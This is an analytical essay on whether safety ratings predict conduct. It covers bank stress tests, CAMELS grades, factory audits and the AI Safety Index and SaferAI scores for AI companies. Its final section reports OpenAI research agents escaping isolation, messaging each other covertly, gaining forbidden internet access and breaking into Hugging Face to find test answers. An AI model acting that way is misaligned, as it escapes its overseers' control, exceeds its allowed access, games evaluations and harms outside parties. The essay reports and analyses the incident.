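AIB (2010) announced that it had exceeded the threshold in every scenario. But *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut* (The Irish Times) reports that the pass assumed AIB would raise €7.4 billion, which the Irish regulator had demanded after its own stricter test. The European rules allowed supervisors to count capital that a bank had announced but not yet raised.

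The 2010 sample also only had to cover half of each country's banking sector. In Ireland two banks were enough, so the test left out Anglo Irish Bank, which had received €29.3 billion of capital from the state by the end of 2010. Four months after the results came out, Ireland asked the EU and the International Monetary Fund for a bailout.

The March 2011 figures come from a new review, in which an outside firm assessed the banks' loans. The Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Banking Stabilisation Measures* reports that the review found four institutions needed €24 billion more. Errors in the 2010 test explain only part of the difference, because the new review also looked further ahead, required banks to sell assets at a loss and added €5.3 billion in case of losses after 2013. Even so, a 2010 test that examined the loans properly would surely have been less reassuring.

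Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that lent mainly to local governments, also held €57.5 billion of government bonds at the end of 2010, many of them from Italy, Greece and other countries in difficulty. The 2010 test applied its fall in bond prices only to trading books, the securities that banks hold for resale, but Dexia kept most of its government bonds outside its trading book. The French state auditor, the Cour des comptes, described this in *Dexia* (2013) as a bias that supervisors knowingly accepted and that greatly understated Dexia's risk.

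The French auditor considers that the 2011 test corrected the bias, and Dexia passed that one too. But the test did not mark down government debt, even though the EBA could see the danger. The European Court of Auditors' *European banking supervision taking shape* (2014) reports the EBA's later explanation that it had been unable to do so without contradicting the official position of EU governments.

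Neither test covered liquidity, a bank's ability to pay out cash on demand. In June 2011 Dexia still depended on €96 billion of short-term funding. The 2011 test also did not verify the loan quality that each bank reported. The banks calculated their own results, national supervisors checked them, and the EBA had 15 people to review 91 banks in four months, without direct access to any of them.

The good results may themselves have done harm. The Cour des comptes found that they made Dexia, its governments and the European Commission more confident that the bank could bear the risk. Dexia concluded in 2010 that it didn't need more capital.

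In partial defence of the EBA, SNS Bank got into trouble after the two years that the test covered. The EBA had also published each bank's holdings, and these data were more useful than its ranking because anyone who revalued Dexia's bonds at market prices could see how weak the bank's capital was.

A test can also change the result it is supposed to predict. According to the EBA, banks raised €50 billion before the 2011 test was complete so they would pass it. If that money kept some of them from failing, the test served its purpose, but nobody can identify which banks would have failed without it.

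The list of embarrassing cases shows what the tests missed, but it can't show how well they sorted strong banks from weak ones, because it leaves out the banks that passed and survived. Later versions didn't fix everything. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) found that the 2018 test excluded certain risky banks and wasn't severe enough for every country.

### Silicon Valley Bank

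American bank supervisors rely more on examining a bank's internal records. Their CAMELS rating covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They grade each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion of assets between 2019 and 2021, largely on big uninsured deposits from technology companies and their investors. It put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. The state of California closed the bank that morning. These were three of its grades:

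| Component | Before August 2022 | When the bank failed |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 2 | 3 |
| Liquidity | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitivity to market risk | 2 | 2, with a downgrade to 3 planned |

The *Key Takeaways* chapter of the Federal Reserve's own review concludes that supervisors failed to appreciate how vulnerable Silicon Valley Bank was and acted too slowly on the problems they found. A more detailed chapter, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, shows that in November 2021 examiners reported six deficiencies in how the bank managed its liquidity, but still wrote in August 2022 that it had a sufficient buffer of cash and securities.

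By the end of that month, however, the bank's own liquidity test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days of stress. In October managers changed the test's assumptions, which reduced the cash it required by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to examine it in 2023.

Managers had done the same with interest rates. When the bank breached its limit for long-term interest rate risk, they assumed that deposits would stay longer, which reduced the measured risk without changing the real risk.

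Good ratings also led to less checking. Because liquidity was rated strong, examiners reviewed it less closely, and one person often covered liquidity, interest rates and the investment portfolio. When a larger team took over in 2021 and found serious weaknesses, it hesitated to downgrade the bank so soon after colleagues had called it satisfactory. Strong profits also made the weaknesses look less urgent. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommends guidance on weighing future risks alongside financial indicators.

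Standard requirements would have given mixed results. The bank exceeded its capital requirements from 2017 to 2022, and its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024. The bank was also not yet subject to a standard liquidity ratio, which had a full version for the largest banks and a reduced version for banks like this one. The Federal Reserve calculates that in February 2023 the bank would have passed the reduced version at 102.5% and failed the full one at 82.6%.

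The bank hadn't rehearsed an emergency either. It had never made a test transaction with the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve lends to banks in need of cash, and it couldn't move its securities there quickly enough. A rehearsal would have revealed this problem, though it might not have saved a bank that was losing deposits so quickly.

The ratings gave some warning. In August 2022, seven months before the failure, supervisors lowered the overall grade to 3, which signals concern. But they had the evidence for a harsher grade, much as British officials had the findings of Exercise Cygnus before the pandemic.

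### Across thousands of banks, low grades do precede failure

Much like the United States and the United Kingdom in the GHS Index, Dexia and Silicon Valley Bank are famous cases that provide little evidence of how well the grades predict performance on average, which researchers can check for banks.

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used confidential records of all examinations of US commercial banks from 2000 to 2023 and found that CAMELS ratings strongly predict failure within a year. Supervisors had taken a public enforcement action against more than 80% of the banks that failed, compared with 35% of those that didn't.

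By those percentages, the odds of failure were about seven times higher for a bank that had faced enforcement, but most such banks survived. A warning can therefore be quite informative even if failure usually doesn't follow. If 3 in 100 banks fail, the percentages imply that about 7% of banks with an enforcement action fail, compared with about 1% of the others.

Part of this success is circular, because supervisors usually decide when to close a failing bank. A bank with a poor grade may fail partly because the people who gave it the grade are more willing to shut it down. Correia and colleagues found evidence of this at banks whose examinations rotated between federal examiners and more lenient state ones. Banks that happened to get the stricter examiners early in the 2008 crisis were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, a large difference given that only 3.4% of banks in the main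 sample failed.

*A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995) shows how quickly a good bank rating goes out of date. The study covered 9,880 banks, of which 244 failed between April 1988 and March 1990. It ranked the banks by their ratings at the end of 1987, which then had five components, and compared this ranking with the predictions of a statistical model based on seven figures from the banks' public accounts.

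The ratings gave better warning than the public accounts only when the examination was no more than two quarters old. After that, the public accounts were usually better. Silicon Valley Bank's last ratings letter, which concluded the 2021 rating cycle, was nearly seven months old when the bank failed.

The comparison was a fair test of prediction because Cole and Gunther built their model on failures from 1986 to early 1988 and tested it on later ones. The GHS Index team's 2021 analysis had no such separation. Still, the model can't replace inspections, because it needs accurate accounts and examiners help to keep them accurate. Correia and colleagues found that corrections after examinations can explain up to half of the fall in a bank's capital in the five years before it fails.

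Credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, have a similar record for ordinary companies. Over several decades, companies with lower grades have defaulted more often. But the agencies that issue these ratings did very badly with securities built from American home loans. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies had long records for companies but much less experience of how these securities performed when house prices fell nationwide.

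### A certificate weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of the workers. Weeks before the fire, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. RINA had left the inspection to a local firm.

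In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. A safety audit could not have predicted arson, just as a preparedness score could not have predicted when a virus would emerge. But people need usable exits however a fire starts, and exits are among the easiest things for an inspector to check.

One terrible case can't show whether certified factories are safer than others on average. Research on audits gives better evidence about why auditors miss problems. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit instead of its customer, when the same auditor had visited before, and when the audit team had less training. Factories that pay for their own audits might be better run, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that payment changes the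 findings.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues avoided this problem by running an experiment on pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting plants had to hire and pay their own auditors. For a randomly chosen half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

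Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements put the share at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment shows that the usual arrangement was producing false results, but because it changed several things at once, its results don't separate the effect of the payment from that of the repeat measurements.

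Managers who know an inspection is coming can hide some hazards more easily than others. They can unlock a fire exit that morning and lock it again in the evening, but they can't widen a staircase. An announced visit is therefore a reasonable check of the building itself but a poor one of how people use it. In the terms used for countries, it reveals more about capacity than about performance.

### What it takes to check a rating

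Bank ratings are among the best-tested safety grades because so many banks have them and so many banks have failed. Cole and Gunther estimate that a model like theirs typically needs data on 50 to 100 failures. The United States had only 11 bank failures in 1994, so most of that data comes from years when many banks fail. If one of ten rated organisations has a disaster, there is a one-in-ten chance that it will be the lowest-rated one even if the ratings predict nothing. The numbers for AI companies are about that small.

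The failures also need to be reasonably independent of one another. A single fall in house prices hit most of the thousands of mortgage securities together, so they can't be counted as thousands of separate cases. Similarly, researchers could compare some 190 countries in the pandemic, but only against one virus, so a score that did well might not do well against a different virus.

A stable hazard lets researchers apply what they learned from old failures to new ones. Cole and Gunther's model worked from one pair of years to the next, but they left open whether the 1980s failures would be a good guide to those of the 1990s. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew their money faster than those of any earlier large bank, so past runs were a poor guide to how much cash it needed.

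The corrected bank accounts show that access to internal records is valuable, but raters also have to be willing to act on what they find. Supervisors in California had far better information than the raters who scored countries from public documents, but still gave a failing bank a 2 for liquidity.

The Gujarat results are strong evidence that raters should not depend on the organisations they rate for their income, but independence does not guarantee accurate ratings. Dexia and Silicon Valley Bank failed under public supervisors. Credit agencies take fees from the companies they grade, yet their company ratings have been informative. A long public record of defaults probably discourages them from inflating grades, because investors can see when the grades stop predicting defaults. A factory auditor whose mistakes come to light only after a fire has much less to fear from giving a lenient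 grade.

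## How AI companies came to be graded on safety, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish rules for keeping their most capable models from causing severe harm. Each company would define the risks it considered intolerable and explain how it would avoid them. If it couldn't avoid them, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's announcement. The companies had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their rules.

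The number of signatories later grew to 20, and 12 of them have published such rules, usually called safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks what each company has published in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. According to that list, of the other eight signatories, IBM has only summarised its existing practices, Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices, and six, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), have published nothing.

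### How a safety framework works

A framework is a set of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, describes how it will test whether a model has reached the threshold, and promises a response if it has. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the 12 published frameworks. Typical responses include protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, restricting what users can do with the model, and halting its release.

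Meta's framework, for example, covers a model that could break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. A rule for this danger might work as follows (the figures are invented). The company has the model attack ten practice networks, and the model reaches the threshold if it breaks into three or more. The company may then release it only if outside testers who try to get past its safeguards and make it help with an attack succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts.

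Each part of the rule can fail. If the threshold is eight networks out of ten, the warning may come too late. If the testers give the model fewer tools than a real attacker would, it will look weaker than it is. And if the framework's wording is only that the company "may consider" holding the model back, the company doesn't have to act when the model reaches the threshold.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

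The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, published its first report card on AI companies, the *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), in December 2024. Only three of the six companies it graded had published a framework by then. Three more editions followed. The scores use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, with steps for plus and minus grades.

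| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
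| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | | | | F (0.33) |

The large rises in scores between the first two editions are poor evidence that companies became safer. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) uses 33 indicators, down from 42, and largely rewrites the ones on openness. Anthropic's openness grade rose from D+ to A-, a gain of 2.4 points. Because openness is one of six equally weighted domains, that gain accounts for about 0.40 of the company's overall rise of 0.51.

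The first edition also lowered a company's openness grade by one step if the company didn't answer the institute's survey. Only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantial answers, and both got a C, the best openness grade among the six companies. But xAI got an F for risk assessment because it had published no substantive pre-release tests of its models. The penalty explains only part of xAI's lead on openness, since Anthropic would still have had a C- without it.

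The two most recent editions are easier to compare because the summer 2026 edition kept all 35 indicators from the previous one and added two. Scores near the bottom still change a lot between editions. DeepSeek's went from 0.37 to 1.02, then to 0.47, within a year. Its practices may have changed that much, but when a company publishes very little, small differences in how reviewers interpret that material can also change its grade.

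### How the panel reached its grades in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from published policies, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

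The staff sorted this material under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (six indicators), current harms (nine), information sharing (ten), safety frameworks (four), governance (four) and existential safety (four). The existential safety domain covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

Seven reviewers, mostly academics, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They graded against an absolute standard, so every company could in principle get an A. Each reviewer decided how to weigh the indicators within a domain, so one might judge risk assessment mainly by a company's tests of whether its models could help with biological weapons, and another by whether outsiders had checked those tests. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades into a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the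 overall one. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't measure how much the reviewers agree. An average of 2.0 could come from four Cs or from two As and two Fs. The comments the institute quotes show some disagreement. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there.

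Small changes in the grades therefore mean very little. The institute marks OpenAI's move from C+ to C as a decline, but the score fell by only 0.03. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, that drop would have required four of the 42 grades to be one step lower. The panel had also lost two members and gained one since the winter. The institute's text still lists OpenAI's grade as C+ in one place, although the scorecard lists it as C.

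The domain grades are more informative than the overall grades. This table lists the winter 2025 grade first and the summer 2026 grade second.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B, C+ | C+, B- | C+, B- | D, D+ | B-, B | A-, B+ |
| OpenAI | B, C+ | C-, C | C+, C+ | D, D+ | C+, C | B, B- |
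| Google DeepMind | C+, C+ | C, C | C+, C | D, D | C-, C- | C, B- |
| Meta | D, D+ | D+, D- | D+, C- | F, F | D, D+ | D-, D+ |
| Z.ai | D+, F | D, C- | D-, D- | F, F | D, F | C-, D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D, F | D+, C- | F, D- | F, F | D+, D- | D+, D |
| xAI | D, D- | F, F | D+, D | F, F | D, F | C, D |
| DeepSeek | D, F | D+, D- | F, F | F, F | D, F | C-, D- |
| Mistral | –, F | –, F | –, F | –, F | –, F | –, D- |

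Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- after the company weakened its pledge to pause development. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel also found Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies', with clear definitions and provision for outside reviews. Each reviewer chose how to weight these factors, so a framework could get a better grade for its other features even after losing what may be its most important promise.

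Between the winter and the summer, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had answered the institute's survey for the first time, and xAI had stopped answering. Answering is only one of ten indicators for information sharing, but the answers also supply evidence for other domains, such as details of a whistleblowing policy that the public can't see. Some of these changes in rank may reflect what the two companies told the institute rather than how safely they operate.

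The current harms domain differs from the others because it records results. It covers how models score on safety tests and, since 2026, how each company has responded to serious incidents and governs military uses of its AI. An incident in the spring of 2026 could lower a company's grade that July, so it would be circular to say the grade predicted the incident. A fair test needs grades from before the events. The evidence for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025) ended on 8 November 2025, so its grades can be compared with what companies did in 2026.

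The institute acknowledges other weaknesses. Companies control what they disclose, so reviewers often can't tell whether a company does little or just publishes little. The institute can't verify companies' claims and must assume official reports are true. It can't assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because companies rarely share that information. It also thinks it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside.

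### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, has a narrower method. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 frameworks and ignored everything else the companies had published. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may". A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one.

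Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone can look up the passage behind a score and dispute it. Readers can't do this with the AI Safety Index because its individual grades are secret.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, of the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues used a demanding standard taken from industries that have had decades to develop their practices.

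They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best rule any of the 12 had on each criterion.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Defining acceptable risk and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
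| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and who can object | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

A company could therefore score three times the median using only existing practices. The gap is widest for governance, where companies could borrow risk committees and internal audits from banking. Even the best existing practices score low on risk analysis, which suggests that the industry may still lack good methods to copy in that area.

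The 54% is probably somewhat high, though. It is based on the highest of 12 scores on each criterion, which tends to select the researchers' errors in companies' favour. Also, 16 of the 65 top scores belong to companies outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

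Their most relevant finding for prediction is that vague commitments make a company's decisions hard to predict. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discuss pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework described one threshold as speeding up AI research substantially, for example to twice its 2020 to 2024 rate, which an outsider with the right data could have checked. The next version compares the speed only with "historical rates", which an outsider could hardly check even with that data.

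Several thresholds also depend on competitors. Meta's applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so if a rival releases an equally dangerous model first, Meta's model may no longer reach the threshold. Predicting what Meta would do with its model therefore also requires predicting what other developers will release.

If a framework allows a company either to pause or to continue, even a careful reader can't tell from it which the company will do. California law may make this worse by giving large developers' lawyers a good reason to write "may" instead of "will", because the state can fine those developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks.

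Stelling and colleagues don't claim that their scores forecast conduct. They take the documents at face value, so they may overrate a company that breaks its promises and underrate one that does more than it publishes. They also check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company can score well for defining a threshold that is far too high. They suggest that future research examine whether written commitments match practice.

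### Whether the raters agree, and who they are

Both ratings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they differ on the companies below. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the winter 2025 index gave Google DeepMind 2.08 and Meta 1.10. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that scores companies' safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025.

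Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rating measures. Meta's framework describes threats in more detail than Google DeepMind's and promises more monitoring after release, but Google DeepMind does better in ratings that also cover research and model documentation. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that "safety" covers several different things in these ratings, and anyone trying to predict how a company will behave has to guess which of them matters.

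Five companies appear in both SaferAI's ranking and the winter index, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.7. With so few companies, a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance. The GHS Index and the ReadyScore agreed more closely, and their comparison covered far more than five countries.

The limited agreement between raters is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's assessment of the frameworks in its index. In 2026 its own reviewers graded the frameworks, but they still used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The index also draws on AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. If SaferAI has overlooked something in a framework, the index may well have overlooked it too.

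The raters have interests of their own. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training large AI models, as TIME noted when the first edition came out. Its chair, Max Tegmark, greeted the latest edition by saying that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The institute lists that statement among its projects. Its press release for the winter edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), mentions that Z.ai's chief executive had signed the statement.

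An organisation that campaigns for regulation benefits when companies look unsafe, whereas factory auditors had reason to keep their customers happy. The institute's incentive could lower all the grades, but it gives no obvious reason to favour one company over another, except companies that share the institute's views on policy. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs an organisation that lobbies for AI regulation, which many people would consider a conflict even if no money is involved.

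SaferAI's conflict of interest concerns only G42, whose framework it helped to write. That framework then came third of the 12 and got 90% both for its risk committee and for its external audits. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role. Three of them had also helped to write the risk management scheme behind their criteria, so G42's framework was judged on criteria that its own advisers had helped to shape. The framework may be good, but its rank is weaker evidence about G42 than OpenAI's rank is about OpenAI.

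METR avoids many of these problems by not grading companies. Its list shows only whether each signatory kept its promise to publish a framework, which anyone can check. The list doesn't measure the quality of the frameworks, and METR warns readers not to take it as an endorsement.

### The case for grading companies anyway

The graders mainly want to change what companies do. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), argues that competition often rewards profit over safety, and that visible comparisons create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Stelling and colleagues add that once one company makes a commitment, its rivals can no longer easily dismiss the same commitment as impractical. A detailed score also shows a company what to fix. The GHS Index was created with much the same hopes for governments.

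There are some signs that the grades lead companies to disclose more. Two of six companies gave substantial answers to the institute's survey in 2024, and five of nine did in 2026. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only company that had published its whistleblowing policy. The institute advised Anthropic to do the same, and a year later Anthropic had. But OpenAI had published its policy only after journalists exposed its restrictive agreements with departing staff. New laws in Europe and California were also pushing companies to publish more, so it is unclear how much of the change is due to the grades.

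The improvements have also been mostly in disclosure, which takes little effort. Anthropic's grade for existential safety was D+ in December 2024 and again in July 2026, while its models became much more capable. This is disappointing in the domain the institute considers most neglected, and it suggests that bad grades alone don't lead companies to produce a plan for controlling very advanced AI. Perhaps nobody knows how to write such a plan yet.

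Grading is easier to defend where it exposes gaps that all the companies share. In 2026 the reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run trials with human participants to measure how much its current flagship model would help someone cause serious harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after staff were already using it widely. These findings would be useful even if the ranking of the companies were completely wrong. The best argument for keeping the pandemic scorecards is also that the gaps they expose are useful to know about even if the rankings are wrong.

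### The same design as the pandemic scorecards?

The GHS Index and the AI ratings both rely on documents. Countries lost points for laboratories they had never written about, and companies get little or no credit for safeguards they haven't published. The Future of Life Institute's survey of companies helps more than the GHS Index's comments from governments did, because more than half of the companies answered it, while few governments commented on their scores. But companies assess themselves in the survey, and the institute cannot visit them to check their answers, as WHO teams did with countries.

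The GHS Index and the AI Safety Index also both reward disclosure. The GHS Index did so by accident, because its raters found more evidence about governments that put more online. In the AI Safety Index, disclosure explicitly counts for a sixth of the grade and probably affects most of the rest. There are good reasons to want companies to be open, but an open company may not act more cautiously than a secretive one when a rival is about to overtake it.

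The weights are as open to dispute as the GHS Index's were, but they are harder to examine because the AI companies' reviewers each use private weights, while anyone can recalculate the GHS Index with different ones. Weighting the domains equally is also a choice, and it makes publishing system prompts and policy positions count as much as having plans to control superhuman AI. Removing the information-sharing domain from the 2026 letter grades would change the order only by moving Alibaba Cloud above Z.ai, which leads it by 0.01. The leading companies would stay ahead under almost any weights, as the United States and the United Kingdom would have in the 2019 GHS Index.

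Differences in exposure and disclosure could distort a comparison of AI companies' safety grades with their incidents, as they did the early comparisons of pandemic rankings with COVID-19 deaths. The three top-graded companies have large research teams and publish a lot, much as rich countries had better laboratories and better government websites. They also build some of the most capable models, so they are more exposed to dangerous situations than a company whose models can't yet do much harm.

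These grades differ from the GHS Index in using expert judgement. A panel can notice that a plan is outdated or evasive, which the Index's yes-or-no questions would mostly not reveal. However, another panel might give different grades.

The Future of Life Institute, like the makers of the GHS Index, doesn't claim to make forecasts, and in 2025 it advised readers to treat its results as one input among many. But it describes the existential safety domain as a measure of "preparedness for managing extreme risks", and it wants the public to be able to "discern genuine safety measures from empty commitments". Judging whether a commitment is empty means judging whether the company will keep it, so the second aim involves at least some prediction.

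The AI ratings assess authority more directly than the GHS Index assessed leadership. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the dangers of new models and makes recommendations. But OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, and the panel of the AI Safety Index has asked the company to remove that power. The panel couldn't work out which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the wishes of senior executives. A published framework can show who has the authority to stop a release, but not whether that person would use it in the week before a launch, with a competitor's model already on sale.

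## How graded AI companies acted under pressure, 2025 to 2026

The winter 2025 grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) are the fairest test so far of whether AI safety grades predict conduct, because the panel assigned them before the events of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above 2, and the other five companies scored below 1.2.

A company can handle one part of a crisis well and another badly. It may fail to prevent an accident but notice it quickly, or notice it quickly but tell nobody. It may fix the cause or blame someone else. It may also drop promises it made when they were easy to keep.

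### The pledges to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy's central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026, less than four months after the cutoff for evidence used in the winter grades.

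Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Many of the company's plans for future safeguards are now public goals on which it will grade its own progress, "rather than being hard commitments".

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds turned out to be blurry. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer studies finish only after more powerful models have arrived. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some safeguards for more capable models, such as protecting model weights from the most capable governments, may be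 impossible for one company to build alone. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

These are serious reasons, and Anthropic had kept an earlier part of the policy in May 2025, when it introduced the safeguards required for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. But a promise to pause matters mainly when a company would lose a lot by pausing, and it would lose the most when competitors are moving fast. If fast competitors are a reason to drop the promise, outsiders could learn little from it about what Anthropic would do in the situation the promise was written for.

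One reviewer in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) described similar changes at three companies besides Anthropic. The reviewer found that OpenAI's updated framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated. The index doesn't date these changes, so some may have come before the winter grades.

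The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both argued that nobody can slow down alone, according to Semafor. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all three want competitors in several countries to stop at the same time, on terms everyone can verify.

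The winter grades for safety frameworks did not distinguish companies that would keep their pledges from those that wouldn't. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had a C+, and Meta had a D+. The other four companies had committed to little. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework, and the summer panel found nothing in xAI's that tied crossing a threshold to a decision about release. Counting broken pledges would make these four look better than they should, because a company that never promised to pause can't break that promise.

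### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. It meant many of the agents in this training to work separately and without internet access, but some found ways to exchange messages and get online. In July, during a test of hacking skills, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

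| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the shared messages, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4 to 8 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, OpenAI repairs the affected system, and agents get online again |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI system |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert |
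| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the break-in to detect the problem and two more to disclose it. Counting from late May, it took nearly eight weeks, although some staff had seen early signs almost at once. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The information was inside the company but didn't reach the people who could have acted on it, as happened in Britain after Exercise Cygnus.

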